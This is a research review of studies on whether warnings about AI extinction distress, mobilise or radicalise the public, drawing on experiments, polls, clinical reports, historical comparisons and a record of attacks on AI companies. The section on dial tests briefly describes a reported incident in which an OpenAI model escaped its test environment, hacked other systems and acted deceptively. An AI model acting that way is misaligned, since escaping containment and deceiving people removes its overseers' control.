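The largest study tested a common complaint about extinction warnings, that they distract the public from harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* between February and June 2024. They recruited 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States.

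One group read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Other groups read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in tone.

The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of how capable AI is of causing such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale the rise was 0.31, which was no longer significant after correcting for multiple hypothesis tests.

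The experiments gave inconsistent results on whether extinction headlines distract people from AI's present harms. In the first, the headlines also raised ratings of AI's capability to cause those harms, by 0.18 points. In the second, people rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which would support the complaint of distraction. The third and largest experiment found a rise of 0.11 points that could easily be chance. Its data are consistent with a fall of up to about 0.2 points, so any distraction is probably small. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, accepts this for individuals but notes that talk of extinction could still draw funding or regulators' attention away from present harms.

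Wilson's pilot study, *Effective AI Outreach*, found much larger changes but used a much weaker method. Wilson gave each of 100 Americans, 20 of them friends or relatives, one of four short texts and asked whether it had changed their views. After about three minutes, 79% said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks and 81% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. The study had no control group, and participants may have reported a change out of politeness. Concern rose most after a story in which people gradually lose control of AI and can no longer switch it off, but the differences between the texts could have been due to chance.

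At a Harvard book event in March 2026, the audience's median estimate of existential risk from AI rose from 50% to 70%. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience before and after a short talk, a moderated conversation and questions. Soares, who gave the talk, is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction by AI, and a co-author of the book under discussion, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kestin, of Harvard's physics department, moderated and raised counterarguments.

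The 20-point rise in the median exaggerates the change, because people chose one of seven ranges and the median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the next one up. The mean rose by only about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people who answered both surveys, 54 gave the same answer twice, 29 gave a higher answer the second time and six gave a lower one. Among people who had known little about the subject, the average answer rose by 12 points. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their answers and none raised them.

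Without a control group, nobody can tell how much of the change came from the arguments and how much from social pressure in a hall full of interested people. The audience was also far from typical, since 93% agreed beforehand that reducing the risk should be a global priority.

The Harvard figures are also weak evidence about despair. People were asked to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention", so someone who answered 70% might have been quite hopeful that governments would intervene. Another 40 people answered the first survey but not the second, so if anyone left early because the talk upset them, the results would not include them.

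### Fearful and hopeful versions

The experiment that most closely examined framing was in Johanna Roniger's master's dissertation at the University of Oxford. She divided 1,200 Americans among a control group and three groups that each read a different article about AI risk. All three articles explained that future AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or by escaping human control. The fearful article discussed only the risks, the hopeful one stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope. Lightspeed Grants partly funded the study.

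The fearful article raised perceptions of the risk most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. The fearful article cut the share of people who called the risk of extinction extremely low to a third of the control group's share, and raised the share who called it extremely high from 2% to 9%. If the groups were equal in size, the second change is from about 6 people to about 27. Any harm from the article would probably be concentrated among people who see the risk as extremely high.

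All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. The hopeful article increased it most, though the differences between the articles were not significant. Its readers were more likely to think that regulation would work and to find the article credible, which fits the finding from health research that frightening messages work better when they offer an effective remedy. The fearful article produced the most support for a six-month pause in AI development, and readers who felt hopeful were less likely to support one. The hopeful and fearful articles both slightly increased people's intentions to read and talk about AI risks.

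A campaigner who wants a pause would therefore get different advice from one who wants a regulator, but the advice is tentative in both cases. Roniger wrote that she had tested too many things without robust hypotheses, and a commenter pointed out that with only one article per emotion, some other feature of the articles could explain the differences.

Roniger asked people what emotions they had felt while reading, including fear and hope, to check that the articles worked as intended. She has offered to share the data, so someone could count how many readers of the fearful article felt intense fear and almost no hope. That count would still not measure hopelessness, because a person can feel no hope while reading one article and be optimistic about the rest of their life.

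### Whether the warning moves people to act

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) examines which messages would make people take action, such as signing a petition or contacting their representative. The paper, from the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, argues for a public movement to demand regulation of AI. In October 2025 the researchers surveyed 1,063 Americans on 18 messages, three on each of six themes.

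The experiment used maximum difference scaling. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the best and the worst of four randomly chosen messages each time. Each message appeared about 3,500 times. Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, those about inequality and mental health did poorly, and those about extinction came last. Extinction was the worst or second-worst theme for most demographic groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

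This method shows which message people prefer, but not whether any message has an effect. One theme has to come last even if all six would persuade people. There was no control group, and people were predicting what would move them, which may differ from what actually moves them. Keeping all the messages equally short may also put the extinction theme at a disadvantage, because most people need some explanation before they can see how AI could kill everyone.

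A later British trial avoided some of these problems and reached a similar result. Social Change Lab, which studies social movements, ran the trial in March 2026 with 3,467 adults. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), an essay by a technology entrepreneur, describes it. The trial randomised participants and measured their willingness to act on different harms from AI. On an index where environmental harms scored 100, job losses scored 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14. By the end, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

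The top theme scored exactly 100, so the index probably shows each harm relative to the strongest one. If so, the extinction message's score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people would act, or that the message had no effect. Social Change Lab's funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, asked for $52,750 to run message experiments in Britain and the United States, again to find out what mobilises people.

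Both results predate the warnings of September 2026, and events may have made extinction easier to imagine since then. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) offers some evidence for this. Participants in dial tests turn a dial to show how they react to a script as they hear it. Engagious held two rounds in July and August 2026, with separate groups of conservative and liberal men and women.

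In the first round, the script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with the incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and acted deceptively. Most participants had not heard of the incident, many were horrified, and the danger no longer seemed far-fetched to them.

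Engagious recommends starting with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, then describing the incident, then future catastrophe, and ending with specific measures such as government testing and a way to switch AI off in a crisis. The advice is plausible, but the report gives no sample size and does not name the client. The incident may also not explain all of the improvement, because the script changed in other ways between the rounds. For example, the new version acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction.

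Engagious treated participants' horror as a sign that the message worked, and immediately followed it with proposals for regulation. Some of the liberal participants doubted that governments would enforce the rules competently or that companies would obey them. Research on frightening messages suggests that they are least productive when listeners accept the danger but not the remedy. The report does not describe how those participants felt afterwards, so we can't tell from it whether the horror harmed them.

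Warnings about jobs and children may not be safer than warnings about extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that the public sees AI as part of a wider set of pressures that already leave many people, especially poorer people, feeling aggrieved. One of their focus-group participants complained that rich people in technology see only dollar signs. Messages that draw on such grievances could give readers more to do, but also someone to resent, and nobody has tested which effect is larger.

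The paper also reports that online searches about AI-linked suicides and AI regulation rose sharply after news of young people's deaths, and it describes that interest as an opening for campaigns. Using those deaths in a campaign would again risk imitation. The paper's phrase "AI-driven suicides" also attributes a death to one cause, which WHO advises against.

### Whether thoughts of death make people dismiss the warning

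The paper partly uses terror management theory to explain why warnings of extinction performed so badly. According to this psychological theory, people reminded of their own death defend their self-esteem and their existing view of the world, so they may play down or reject the message that reminded them. The paper also suggests that people underestimate exponential growth and engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives. It acknowledges that it has no direct experimental evidence that any of this happens with AI.

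The paper's own ranking does not fit well with the explanation that people turn away from thoughts of death. Weapons of mass destruction also bring death to mind, but messages about them did better than messages about extinction. Messages about children were among the strongest, even though focus-group participants connected that subject with the deaths of two teenagers. The explanation could still hold if people turn away only from thoughts of their own death, but then messages about weapons that could kill the reader should have done badly too.

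Roniger's results also suggest that reminders of death don't lead people to deny the danger, since far fewer readers of the fearful article called the risk extremely low. But readers found that article less credible than the hopeful one, which could be a mild defensive reaction or a sensible response to an article that gave only one side.

Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* studied the 26% of Americans who disagreed with the 2023 statement on extinction. The most common reason they gave, which 36% of them mentioned, was that other priorities mattered more, particularly climate change. Fear of death may still have played a part, since people might not recognise it in themselves. But a belief that other priorities matter more would also explain why a message about jobs beats one about extinction.

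Other polls don't suggest that the public avoids the subject of extinction. In the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, extinction was among the top reasons people gave for not developing advanced AI. The institute campaigns against developing such systems, and asking people for reasons to stop encourages them to name serious harms. Even so, people who couldn't bear to think about extinction would presumably have picked another reason.

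The claim that thoughts of death make people dismiss extinction warnings is unproven and probably not the main explanation. The dial tests suggest that implausibility is a bigger obstacle. A real incident persuaded people who had dismissed the executives' warnings, although the danger was just as deadly in both scripts. *Existential Anxiety and Psychological Defense Mechanisms in the AI Era* (Zhou, 2026) proposes to study a related idea by comparing the defences of people with high and low anxiety, but the conference abstract contains a hypothesis and no results.

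A direct test would compare two warnings with the same probability, date and cause. In one, everyone dies, and in the other, people survive but permanently lose control of their future. If more readers disputed the first warning, thoughts of death would be a likely reason.

### What the studies measured

*Exposure to the Concept of AI-Only Social Media* came closer to measuring distress. It randomly assigned 170 Americans to read an article about either social networks where AI systems talk to one another or AI in the service of people. The article on AI-only networks raised perceptions of AI as an existential threat, mostly among heavy users of AI, and general anxiety about AI showed a similar pattern. That article described a new technology and did not warn of extinction.

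| Study | People | Comparison | Main outcomes | Closest measure to despair or violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | 10,800 | No headlines, or headlines on other aspects of AI | How capable AI is of causing harms, how likely they are and how serious; support for a petition | Feelings towards AI, in one of the three experiments |
| Roniger | 1,200 | No article on AI risk | Perceived risk; support for regulation and a pause; plans to read and talk about AI | Fear and hope while reading |
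| Trippenbach and colleagues | 1,063 | Other messages | Which messages would lead people to act | None |
| Social Change Lab's trial | 3,467 | Other harms from AI | Willingness to act; signing a petition | None reported |
| Kestin and Soares | 89 | None | Estimated risk, confidence, priority | None |
| Engagious | Not stated | An earlier script, with no control group | Reactions to scripts and policies | Researchers' remark that many were horrified |
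| Wilson | 100 | None | Self-reported change in concern and in support for regulation | Concern about catastrophe |
| *Exposure to the Concept of AI-Only Social Media* | 170 | Article on AI that serves people | Perceived existential threat | General anxiety about AI |

The gap has more to do with the researchers' aims than with cost. Most of them wanted to know what persuades or mobilises people, and Hoes and Gilardi wanted to know whether one worry displaces another. A trial needs about 390 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations in hopelessness, which is about the size of the benefit from recovery stories in vulnerable people. Every experiment by Hoes and Gilardi was large enough for that, so they would only have needed to add a few questions about hopelessness.

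### Why no trial can count attacks

Attacks are far too rare for researchers to count them instead of using questionnaires. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in 10 million commits an attack in a given year. If reading a warning doubled that risk, there would be only one more attacker for every 10 million readers. Nobody knows the true rates.

The formula for the size of a suicide trial also applies to attacks. Here p₁ is the rate without the warning, p₂ the rate with it and n the number of people in each group. The 2.8 is there because a trial can reliably detect a difference only if it is about 2.8 times its standard error, the amount by which it typically varies through chance:

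n = 2.8² × (p₁ + p₂) ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

With p₁ = 0.0000001 and p₂ = 0.0000002, n is about 235 million. The trial would need about 470 million people in total, more than the population of the United States, and would compare roughly 24 attackers in one group with 47 in the other. Larger effects are easier to detect, but not by enough to help:

| If the warning multiplied the risk by | People needed in each group |
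|---|---|
| 1.5 | 785 million |
| 2 | 235 million |
| 3 | 79 million |
| 10 | 11 million |

In an ordinary experiment with 5,000 people in each group, the expected number of attackers among those who read the warning would be 0.001. The experiment could reliably detect an effect only if about one reader in 640 became an attacker, which is more than 15,000 times the assumed rate. All of these experiments presumably ended without violence, but that is no evidence that the warnings are safe.

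The effect could still matter, because if warnings doubled the risk that a reader became an attacker, there would be ten extra attackers in a year among 100 million readers. Nearly everyone has already seen such a warning, so a trial would now compare people who had read one more with people who had read one fewer, which would shrink any difference between the groups.

### What substitute outcomes can stand for

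Researchers have to measure something that is more common than the harm and that they believe is connected to it, such as a hopelessness score or a question about whether violence is justified. Medical researchers call this a surrogate outcome and have learned to be wary of it. In an American trial in the 1980s, drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats after a heart attack also increased deaths, although irregular heartbeats were a known sign of danger. A surrogate is useful only if it predicts the harm and changing it also changes the harm.

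Perceived risk is a poor measure of despair because many people who think extinction fairly likely do not seem to worry about it. Wilson cites a 2023 survey of Americans in which 22% thought extinction by AI at least moderately likely within 50 years, while 72% worried little or not at all about AI in daily life. So the rise in estimates at Harvard, for example, does not show that the audience became more distressed.

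Hopelessness and suicidal thoughts are better substitutes, and the trials of recovery stories have shown that researchers can follow suicidal thoughts in vulnerable people for weeks. But a brief rise in hopelessness after reading an article may not be as dangerous as the lasting hopelessness of someone who is ill. Questioning participants again a few weeks later would help to tell the two apart, but none of the studies in the table reports doing this.

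Signing a petition is an act, so it is stronger evidence than a stated intention, but it shows only that people take part lawfully. A message could make most readers more likely to sign and also increase hostility among a few.

Approval of violence is the weakest of these substitutes, because so few people who express it ever act. In LSU's *Louisiana Common Ground Survey 2026 Results* (2026), 14% of respondents said violence can sometimes be justified to achieve political goals, and some may have been thinking of a revolution against a dictator. Questions about specific acts against staff of AI companies would be more informative.

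Attacks are too rare for a trial to count, and for the same reason researchers can't show that approval of violence is a good substitute measure, even with better questions. To show this, they would need to question people and then wait to see who attacked. At one attacker per 10 million people a year, they would have to follow a million people for ten years to expect a single case.

Measures that stand in for deaths and attacks are most useful for comparing two wordings of the same warning. If one wording leaves readers more hopeless or more willing to excuse an attack, and teaches them no more, a writer has good reason to choose the other, even without knowing how many deaths or attacks that choice would prevent.

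A substitute measure is much less useful for showing that a warning is harmless, especially if researchers report only averages. Suppose one reader in 200 became much more hopeless, by two standard deviations, and nobody else changed. The average would rise by 0.01 standard deviations, and a trial would need about 157,000 people in each group to detect it. Counting people with severe scores is more sensitive. A trial with about 1,150 people per group, slightly fewer than in the third experiment by Hoes and Gilardi, could detect a rise in severe hopelessness from 2% to 4%.

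## Surveys and clinical reports of fear and despair about AI

Most Americans now worry that AI could threaten humanity's survival, but polls are a poor measure of how many of them are in distress about it. For judging whether warnings do harm, the number in distress matters more than the number who worry.

### How many people fear extinction

Estimates depend on how strongly a respondent has to feel to be counted. In a September 2026 Politico poll, about two thirds of Americans saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity (Tangermann, 2026, *Americans Are Officially More Scared of AI*). Later that month, Quinnipiac University Poll found that 73% of adults were concerned, including 38% who were very concerned. In Jain's poll, which came before the September warnings, only about a quarter thought extinction likely.

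Some of those people may not have rogue AI in mind. When Quinnipiac asked respondents which concerned them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own.

Tangermann also reports the 2026 results of Chapman University's annual survey of American fears, in which AI's effect on politics ranked third and its effect on the economy seventh. Both ranked above the death or serious illness of a loved one and, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026), above climate change and running short of money. But neither item was about extinction, and Chapman ranks fears by how many people say they are afraid, which doesn't show how much a fear troubles them.

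Fear for jobs is about as common as fear of extinction, and a headline about "AI anxiety" could refer to either. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 71% of American adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. The Decoder reports a survey by Anthropic in which 64% worried that AI would lead to job losses. Fewer people worry about their own jobs. In a poll of 1,330 people early in the year, Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 28% were very or somewhat worried about losing their own job or hours, or about 40% of those who were working.

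Others fear a future in which people survive but have little to live for. Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, report that 64% of adults thought AI would undermine people's sense of purpose by taking over most tasks. The other 36% chose the opposite statement, that AI would free people to find greater purpose. Someone might despair for this reason without ever having heard an extinction warning.

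### How many people are distressed

Polls on distress ask about AI in general. In the American Psychiatric Association's *Annual Mental Health Poll Finds Americans Anxious About Current Events* (2026), 53% of 2,201 adults were somewhat or very anxious about the impact of emerging technologies, including AI, up from 44% a year earlier. More people (62%) were anxious about current events, and as many about paying their bills. The American Psychological Association, a separate body, found in 2025 that 57% called the rise of AI a significant source of stress, up from 49%, according to MediaPost's *Americans Are Stressed Out By Societal Discord, Technology, Loneliness*.

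KIRO 7's *1 in 4 Americans are anxious about AI* (2026) reported an estimate by the therapy company Thriveworks that only 25% of Americans feel anxious about AI. Thriveworks sells treatment for anxiety, so it had no obvious reason to report a low number. The difference between 25% and 57% is probably due more to how the questions were worded than to any change in public feeling.

The people anxious about AI should include anyone anxious about extinction by AI, along with those who worry about work, privacy or their children. The share distressed about extinction is therefore smaller than these figures, but they don't show how much smaller.

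### Why a poll cannot show that warnings caused distress

A poll might find that people who have read extinction warnings are more anxious than people who haven't. The warnings may have caused the anxiety, but anxious people may also read more alarming news, and losing a job to software may make someone both anxious and interested in AI. A single survey can't show which explanation is right.

In the psychiatrists' poll, anxiety about technology had risen from 44% to 53% by April 2026, five months before Coxon's thread. Over the same year, the share of people who felt more anxious than the year before also rose, from 43% to 48%, so some of the increase in anxiety about technology may be part of a general trend.

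Pew has asked since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. The share who said so rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023, and it has stayed between 50% and 52% since then. ChatGPT reached a mass audience during those months, and the *Statement on AI Risk* appeared in May 2023, so the timing is consistent with either having caused the rise. The three years without a further rise are harder to reconcile with the idea that each new warning makes the public more fearful.

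Quinnipiac's figures cover the period of Coxon's thread. On 30 September, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March. This is mild evidence that the September warnings did not make most people more pessimistic. But a question about daily life could miss a change in fear of extinction, and a national figure could miss severe distress in a small group. To detect such effects, researchers would have to question the same people before and after a warning and compare them with people who had not seen it.

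### What clinicians report

*Artificial intelligence anxiety* (Jo, 2026), a research review written by a Korean psychiatrist, treats AI anxiety, which is not a psychiatric diagnosis, as a form of stress that can worsen problems a person already has. Jo divides it into five kinds: fear of failing to keep up, fear of losing one's job or role, distrust of systems that nobody can explain or control, unease about the boundary between humans and machines, and fear of catastrophe. Jo thinks media stories and warnings from prominent experts may strengthen the fear of catastrophe.

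One kind of fear about AI can lead to another, which makes a patient's main worry hard to identify. A designer who fears for her job may begin to distrust AI companies and then to believe their products will end humanity. Treating only her fear of extinction would then miss its cause, the fear of losing her job.

Jo finds the evidence that AI anxiety causes psychiatric symptoms limited. For example, a study that surveyed 217 Romanian adults once found that stress from using AI was associated with more anxiety and, less strongly, with more depression. This stress accounted for about 12% of the variation in anxiety. The study measured the strain of working with AI, not fear of extinction. The best-known questionnaire on AI anxiety doesn't measure fear of extinction either, since its four scales cover learning, job loss, dependence on AI and humanlike machines.

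An earlier study by doctors in Saudi Arabia touches on extinction, but its results are not credible as a measure of fear of AI. In *Existential anxiety about artificial intelligence (AI)*, Alkhalifah, Bedaiwi and colleagues (2024) reported that 96% of 300 people feared death in connection with AI. Their sample cannot represent the Saudi public. They recruited volunteers through social media in the second half of 2023, used an English-language form and excluded anyone with a mental health diagnosis, and half of the respondents were in their twenties.

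The questions were a bigger problem. Alkhalifah and colleagues took a standard questionnaire about death, fate and meaning and put a phrase about recent AI development before each statement. People who often think anxiously about death could agree whatever they thought of AI. Of the 300 respondents, 143 said they did not know of recent AI such as ChatGPT. The survey counted all but 12 respondents as fearing death because of AI, so it must have counted at least 131 of those 143. According to the published answers, 82% of respondents also denied knowing that life has meaning, so either many people misread the form or somebody mislabelled the answers.

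Therapists' accounts are more believable, though they contain no counts. In the weeks after Coxon's resignation, the Silicon Valley therapist Candice Thompson told the *New York Times* that fears about AI now came up regularly in her work, even with clients outside the technology industry. Coleman quotes her as saying she had "never seen an existential threat like this", which could refer to extinction or to the loss of a career. Therapists also see only people who seek help, and a Silicon Valley practice will have more clients who follow AI closely than most.

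Jo advises clinicians to find out whether a fear is in proportion to the threat, and whether it is disturbing the patient's sleep, work or relationships or has led to suicidal thoughts. Proportion is unusually hard to judge when the fear is of extinction by AI, because leading researchers put the chance of extinction above 10%. A therapist therefore can't regard the belief as a delusion, but can still treat the patient's sleeplessness.

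### Hopelessness and suicidal thinking

The psychiatrist Aaron Beck described hopelessness as negative expectations about the future, including the expectation of bad events one cannot control. Hopelessness is one of the better predictors of suicide. Huen, Ip and colleagues (2015), in *Hope and Hopelessness*, describe a ten-year study of patients with suicidal thoughts in which 11 died by suicide, and ten of the 11 had scored high on Beck's hopelessness scale. That figure doesn't show what share of the high scorers died, though it is sometimes read as a forecast. Most people who feel hopeless do not die by suicide, and many recover.

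Hope is more than the absence of hopelessness. The psychologist Charles Snyder defined it as the determination to reach a goal and the ability to think of ways to reach it. By this definition, a person can expect a bad future and still have hope. Huen and colleagues give the example of people with terminal cancer, who may stop hoping for a cure and begin to hope for comfort, dignity or time with their families.

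In a household survey of 2,106 adults in Hong Kong, Huen and colleagues found that hopelessness was associated with suicidal thoughts, but less strongly among people with more hope. This fits the trials in which stories of coping slightly reduced suicidal thoughts. However, the researchers surveyed people only once, so they could not rule out that suicidal thoughts reduce hope.

The finding may explain why so many people can expect extinction without seeming to be harmed by the belief. Someone may think humanity's prospects are poor and still have personal goals, such as taking a summer trip, raising a child or joining a campaign. Warnings are probably most dangerous for people who already have few such goals and take them as proof that none are worth having. No study has tested this with warnings about AI.

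### Despair among people who work on AI risk

People who think a lot about extinction by AI have written openly about despair. In April 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published a partly joking post on the forum LessWrong that advised colleagues to expect defeat and aim to "die with dignity". Many readers replied with their own ways of coping. Scammell and DivineMango (2022) collected these in *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem* and expanded the list a year later, after rapid advances in AI. They cautioned that such discussions can worsen existing mental health conditions and urged anyone in crisis to see a professional.

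One contributor, the researcher John Wentworth, wrote that most people "freak out" when they first think seriously about the problem. His impression comes from a small community, and people who were coping well had less reason to write, so the posts show that the despair is real but can't be used to estimate how common it is.

Much of the advice resembles Snyder's idea of hope. Jeffrey Ladish objected to the language of dying and proposed looking for moves that might still win, as a card player does when losing. Duncan Sabien suggested that people judge themselves by whether they did their best, a goal they can meet even if AI kills everyone. Anna Salamon advised against working to exhaustion, because for most people the emergency will not be over in a few weeks.

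Another post compared a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe with the lifetime odds of dying in a car crash (about 1%) or of cancer (about 14%), and concluded that the risk need not change anyone's life plans much. This argument depends on the risk being fairly small, so it offers little comfort to a reader who believes the risk is 80%.

### Whether fear of extinction has led to suicide

The polls and clinical accounts don't show whether fear of extinction by AI has contributed to any suicide. Polls don't record deaths, and therapists rarely publish accounts of them. To establish a link credibly, an investigator would have to interview relatives and doctors, read what the person wrote, and work out whether the fear came before the despair or was a symptom of it, since severe depression can convince people that the world is ending. Even then, the investigator could show at most that the fear was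 one cause among several.

Several families have sued AI companies after a relative's suicide, alleging that conversations with a chatbot contributed to it. The suits concern what the chatbot did, regardless of what the person believed about the future of AI. A person's use of a chatbot before their death is weak evidence by itself that the chatbot contributed. In the American Psychiatric Association's poll, 17% of adults had discussed their mental health with a chatbot. Even if chatbots had no effect, a similar share of people who died by suicide might have done so, and probably more, because people in difficulty have more reason to.

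The two kinds of case can overlap. In 2023 the Belgian newspaper *La Libre* reported the suicide of a man who had become intensely anxious about climate change and had confided in a chatbot for weeks. A story like his could be cited against chatbots or against alarming messages about the climate, but a news report can't show how much either contributed.

### Climate anxiety

Climate change is the closest modern comparison, because many young people have heard for years that it threatens humanity. Hickman, Marks and colleagues (2021) surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries for *Climate anxiety in children and young people and their beliefs about government responses to climate change*. Of these, 59% were very or extremely worried about climate change, 56% agreed that humanity is doomed, and more than 45% said their feelings about climate change harmed their daily lives. Respondents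 who believed governments were failing to respond tended to be more distressed. Because respondents were surveyed only once, the study could not show whether that belief caused the distress or what happened to them later.

Other studies of climate anxiety report very different rates. *The direct and indirect effects of climate anxiety on psychological distress* (Boutros, Abou Rjeily and colleagues, 2026) cites 2.35% in a national survey in Canada, 6.1% among Palestinian students and 71.4% in Iraq. Circumstances differ between these countries, but a thirtyfold range suggests that the researchers also measured different things. The Canadian survey counted only anxiety serious enough to concern a clinician.

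Boutros and colleagues also cite an Australian study of 18,800 people, in which 38% of those with very high climate anxiety had distress that interfered with daily life, compared with 22% of those with no concern about the climate.

Boutros and colleagues surveyed 2,844 adults in Egypt, Jordan, Lebanon and Palestine to test whether climate anxiety goes with distress because it lowers hope. The effect they found was tiny (a standardised effect of 0.003, with an interval from 0.001 to 0.005). If climate anxiety does make people despair, the loss of general hope explained almost none of that despair here. Respondents had passed the questionnaire on to friends. Many also lived with war or economic crisis, which may have hidden any effect of the climate.

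### Nuclear anxiety

Fear of nuclear war can be studied over a longer period than fear of AI, because it peaked decades ago. In an annual survey of American high-school seniors, the share who often worried about nuclear war rose from about 7% in 1976 to about 31% in 1982. Psychiatrists including William Beardslee and John Mack feared that the threat was damaging children's ability to plan for a future. Critics replied that the early studies used unrepresentative samples and leading questions. The psychiatrist Robert Coles, who had interviewed children across the country, thought it was mainly the children of well-educated, politically active parents who were afraid.

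If the worry had led many teenagers to suicide, the suicide rate should have risen with the worry. Among Americans aged 15 to 24, the rate was about 12 per 100,000 in both 1976 and 1982. This comparison uses population rates, not data on individuals, and a fall from some other cause could have hidden a small harmful effect. It rules out a large effect unless something else cancelled it.

The television film *The Day After*, which showed a nuclear attack on the American Midwest, came even closer to a mass extinction warning. About 100 million people watched it on 20 November 1983. Educators and psychologists had warned that it might traumatise children, and the network, ABC, sent out guides for viewers. Polls before and after found little change in opinions about nuclear policy, and the national suicide rate barely changed between 1983 and 1984, though a yearly rate would hardly show a rise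 that lasted only a few weeks.

A Finnish study gives some reason not to dismiss the worry. Researchers questioned teenagers just before the Gulf War of 1991 and again about five years later. Those who had frequently feared nuclear war had roughly twice the odds of a common mental disorder, such as depression or anxiety, as young adults. Because the fear came first, the disorder measured later cannot have caused it. But a tendency to worry could have caused both. In that case the fear would have been an early sign of the disorder, and reassuring the teenagers about nuclear war would not have prevented it.

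## Attacks and threats linked to fear of AI

One well-documented attack, in April 2026, was allegedly carried out by a man who feared that AI would cause human extinction. A similar fear probably motivated a threat against the same company five months earlier. Other incidents often mentioned alongside these two concerned data centres, had no clear motive or harmed people who had nothing to do with AI.

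| Date | Alleged act | Grievance | Fear of extinction? | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 to January 2025 | Violence by people linked to the Zizian group, with six deaths | Mostly private disputes | Part of the group's background, but no clear motive | Several prosecutions; death penalty sought in one (August 2025) |
| November 2025 | Threat to kill people at OpenAI's offices | Opposition to advanced AI | Probably | Suspect still missing in July 2026 |
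| 6 April 2026 | Shots at a councillor's home in Indianapolis | A data centre | No sign of it | No suspect named in April reports |
| 10 April 2026 | Firebomb at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, then an approach to its offices | Opposition to AI and its executives | Yes | State and federal charges; not-guilty plea to the state charges |
| 12 April 2026 | Gunfire at the same home | Unclear | Unknown | Two suspects caught |
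| Autumn 2026 | Threat to Anthropic's chief executive | Unclear | Unknown | Anthropic told the police |
| Reported 3 December 2026 | Threat to Anthropic's headquarters from South Korea | Unclear | Unknown | Police visit; nothing dangerous found |

### The April attack

According to *Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026), an FBI agent's sworn statement, a 20-year-old from Texas threw an incendiary device at two neighbouring houses in San Francisco owned by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, at about 3:37 a.m. A gate caught fire and nobody was hurt. At about 5 a.m. the man allegedly arrived at OpenAI's headquarters, tried to break in and told security staff that he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there.

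He was carrying a document, apparently written by him, that opposed AI and the people who run AI companies. One of its three parts was about human extinction. The document also listed the names and addresses of executives, board members and investors. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) describes it as an admission that he tried to kill Altman. But in the agent's account, the text covered both the possibility that Altman would die and the possibility that he would survive, so the man presumably wrote it before the attack, which makes it better evidence of his intent than of his actions.

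Federal prosecutors charged the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's CEO with two offences on 13 April. One carries a sentence of up to 20 years and the other up to ten. The prosecutors said they would treat the case as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that he wanted to change public policy or coerce officials. State prosecutors brought eight charges, including two of attempted murder. He pleaded not guilty to those on 5 May, and a judge soon afterwards ordered him held in jail until trial. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), another judge in July set 19 August for the preliminary hearing, at which a court decides whether the evidence justifies a trial.

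The suspect's lawyers say that he was suffering from acute psychosis. Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home* reports that he had no criminal record and had begun to see a psychiatrist in February. The prosecutor said that he had planned the attack for weeks. Both accounts could be true, because a person with delusions can still plan. The judge at the bail hearing accepted that he might be seriously ill but kept him in jail to protect the public.

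His interest in the dangers of AI began before his treatment. Pause AI, a campaign group that wants to halt the most advanced AI development, says that he joined its public chat server about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages. He had apparently held these concerns for a long time without attacking anyone, so something else must have changed in the last months. Illness is an obvious possibility, but the public evidence doesn't show whether it intensified an existing fear or whether the fear helped to make him ill.

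### The other incidents

Two days after the firebomb, two people aged 25 and 23 allegedly fired at Altman's home from a car. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels*, reports that police caught them and that it was unclear whether they were targeting Altman. He still counts the shooting as part of an escalating pattern, which is premature when the motive is unknown.

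The Indianapolis shooting had a clearer, local motive. Someone fired 13 times at the home of a city councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note opposing such buildings. People who live near planned data centres complain about electricity, water and strained power grids, and they can do so without believing that AI could cause extinction.

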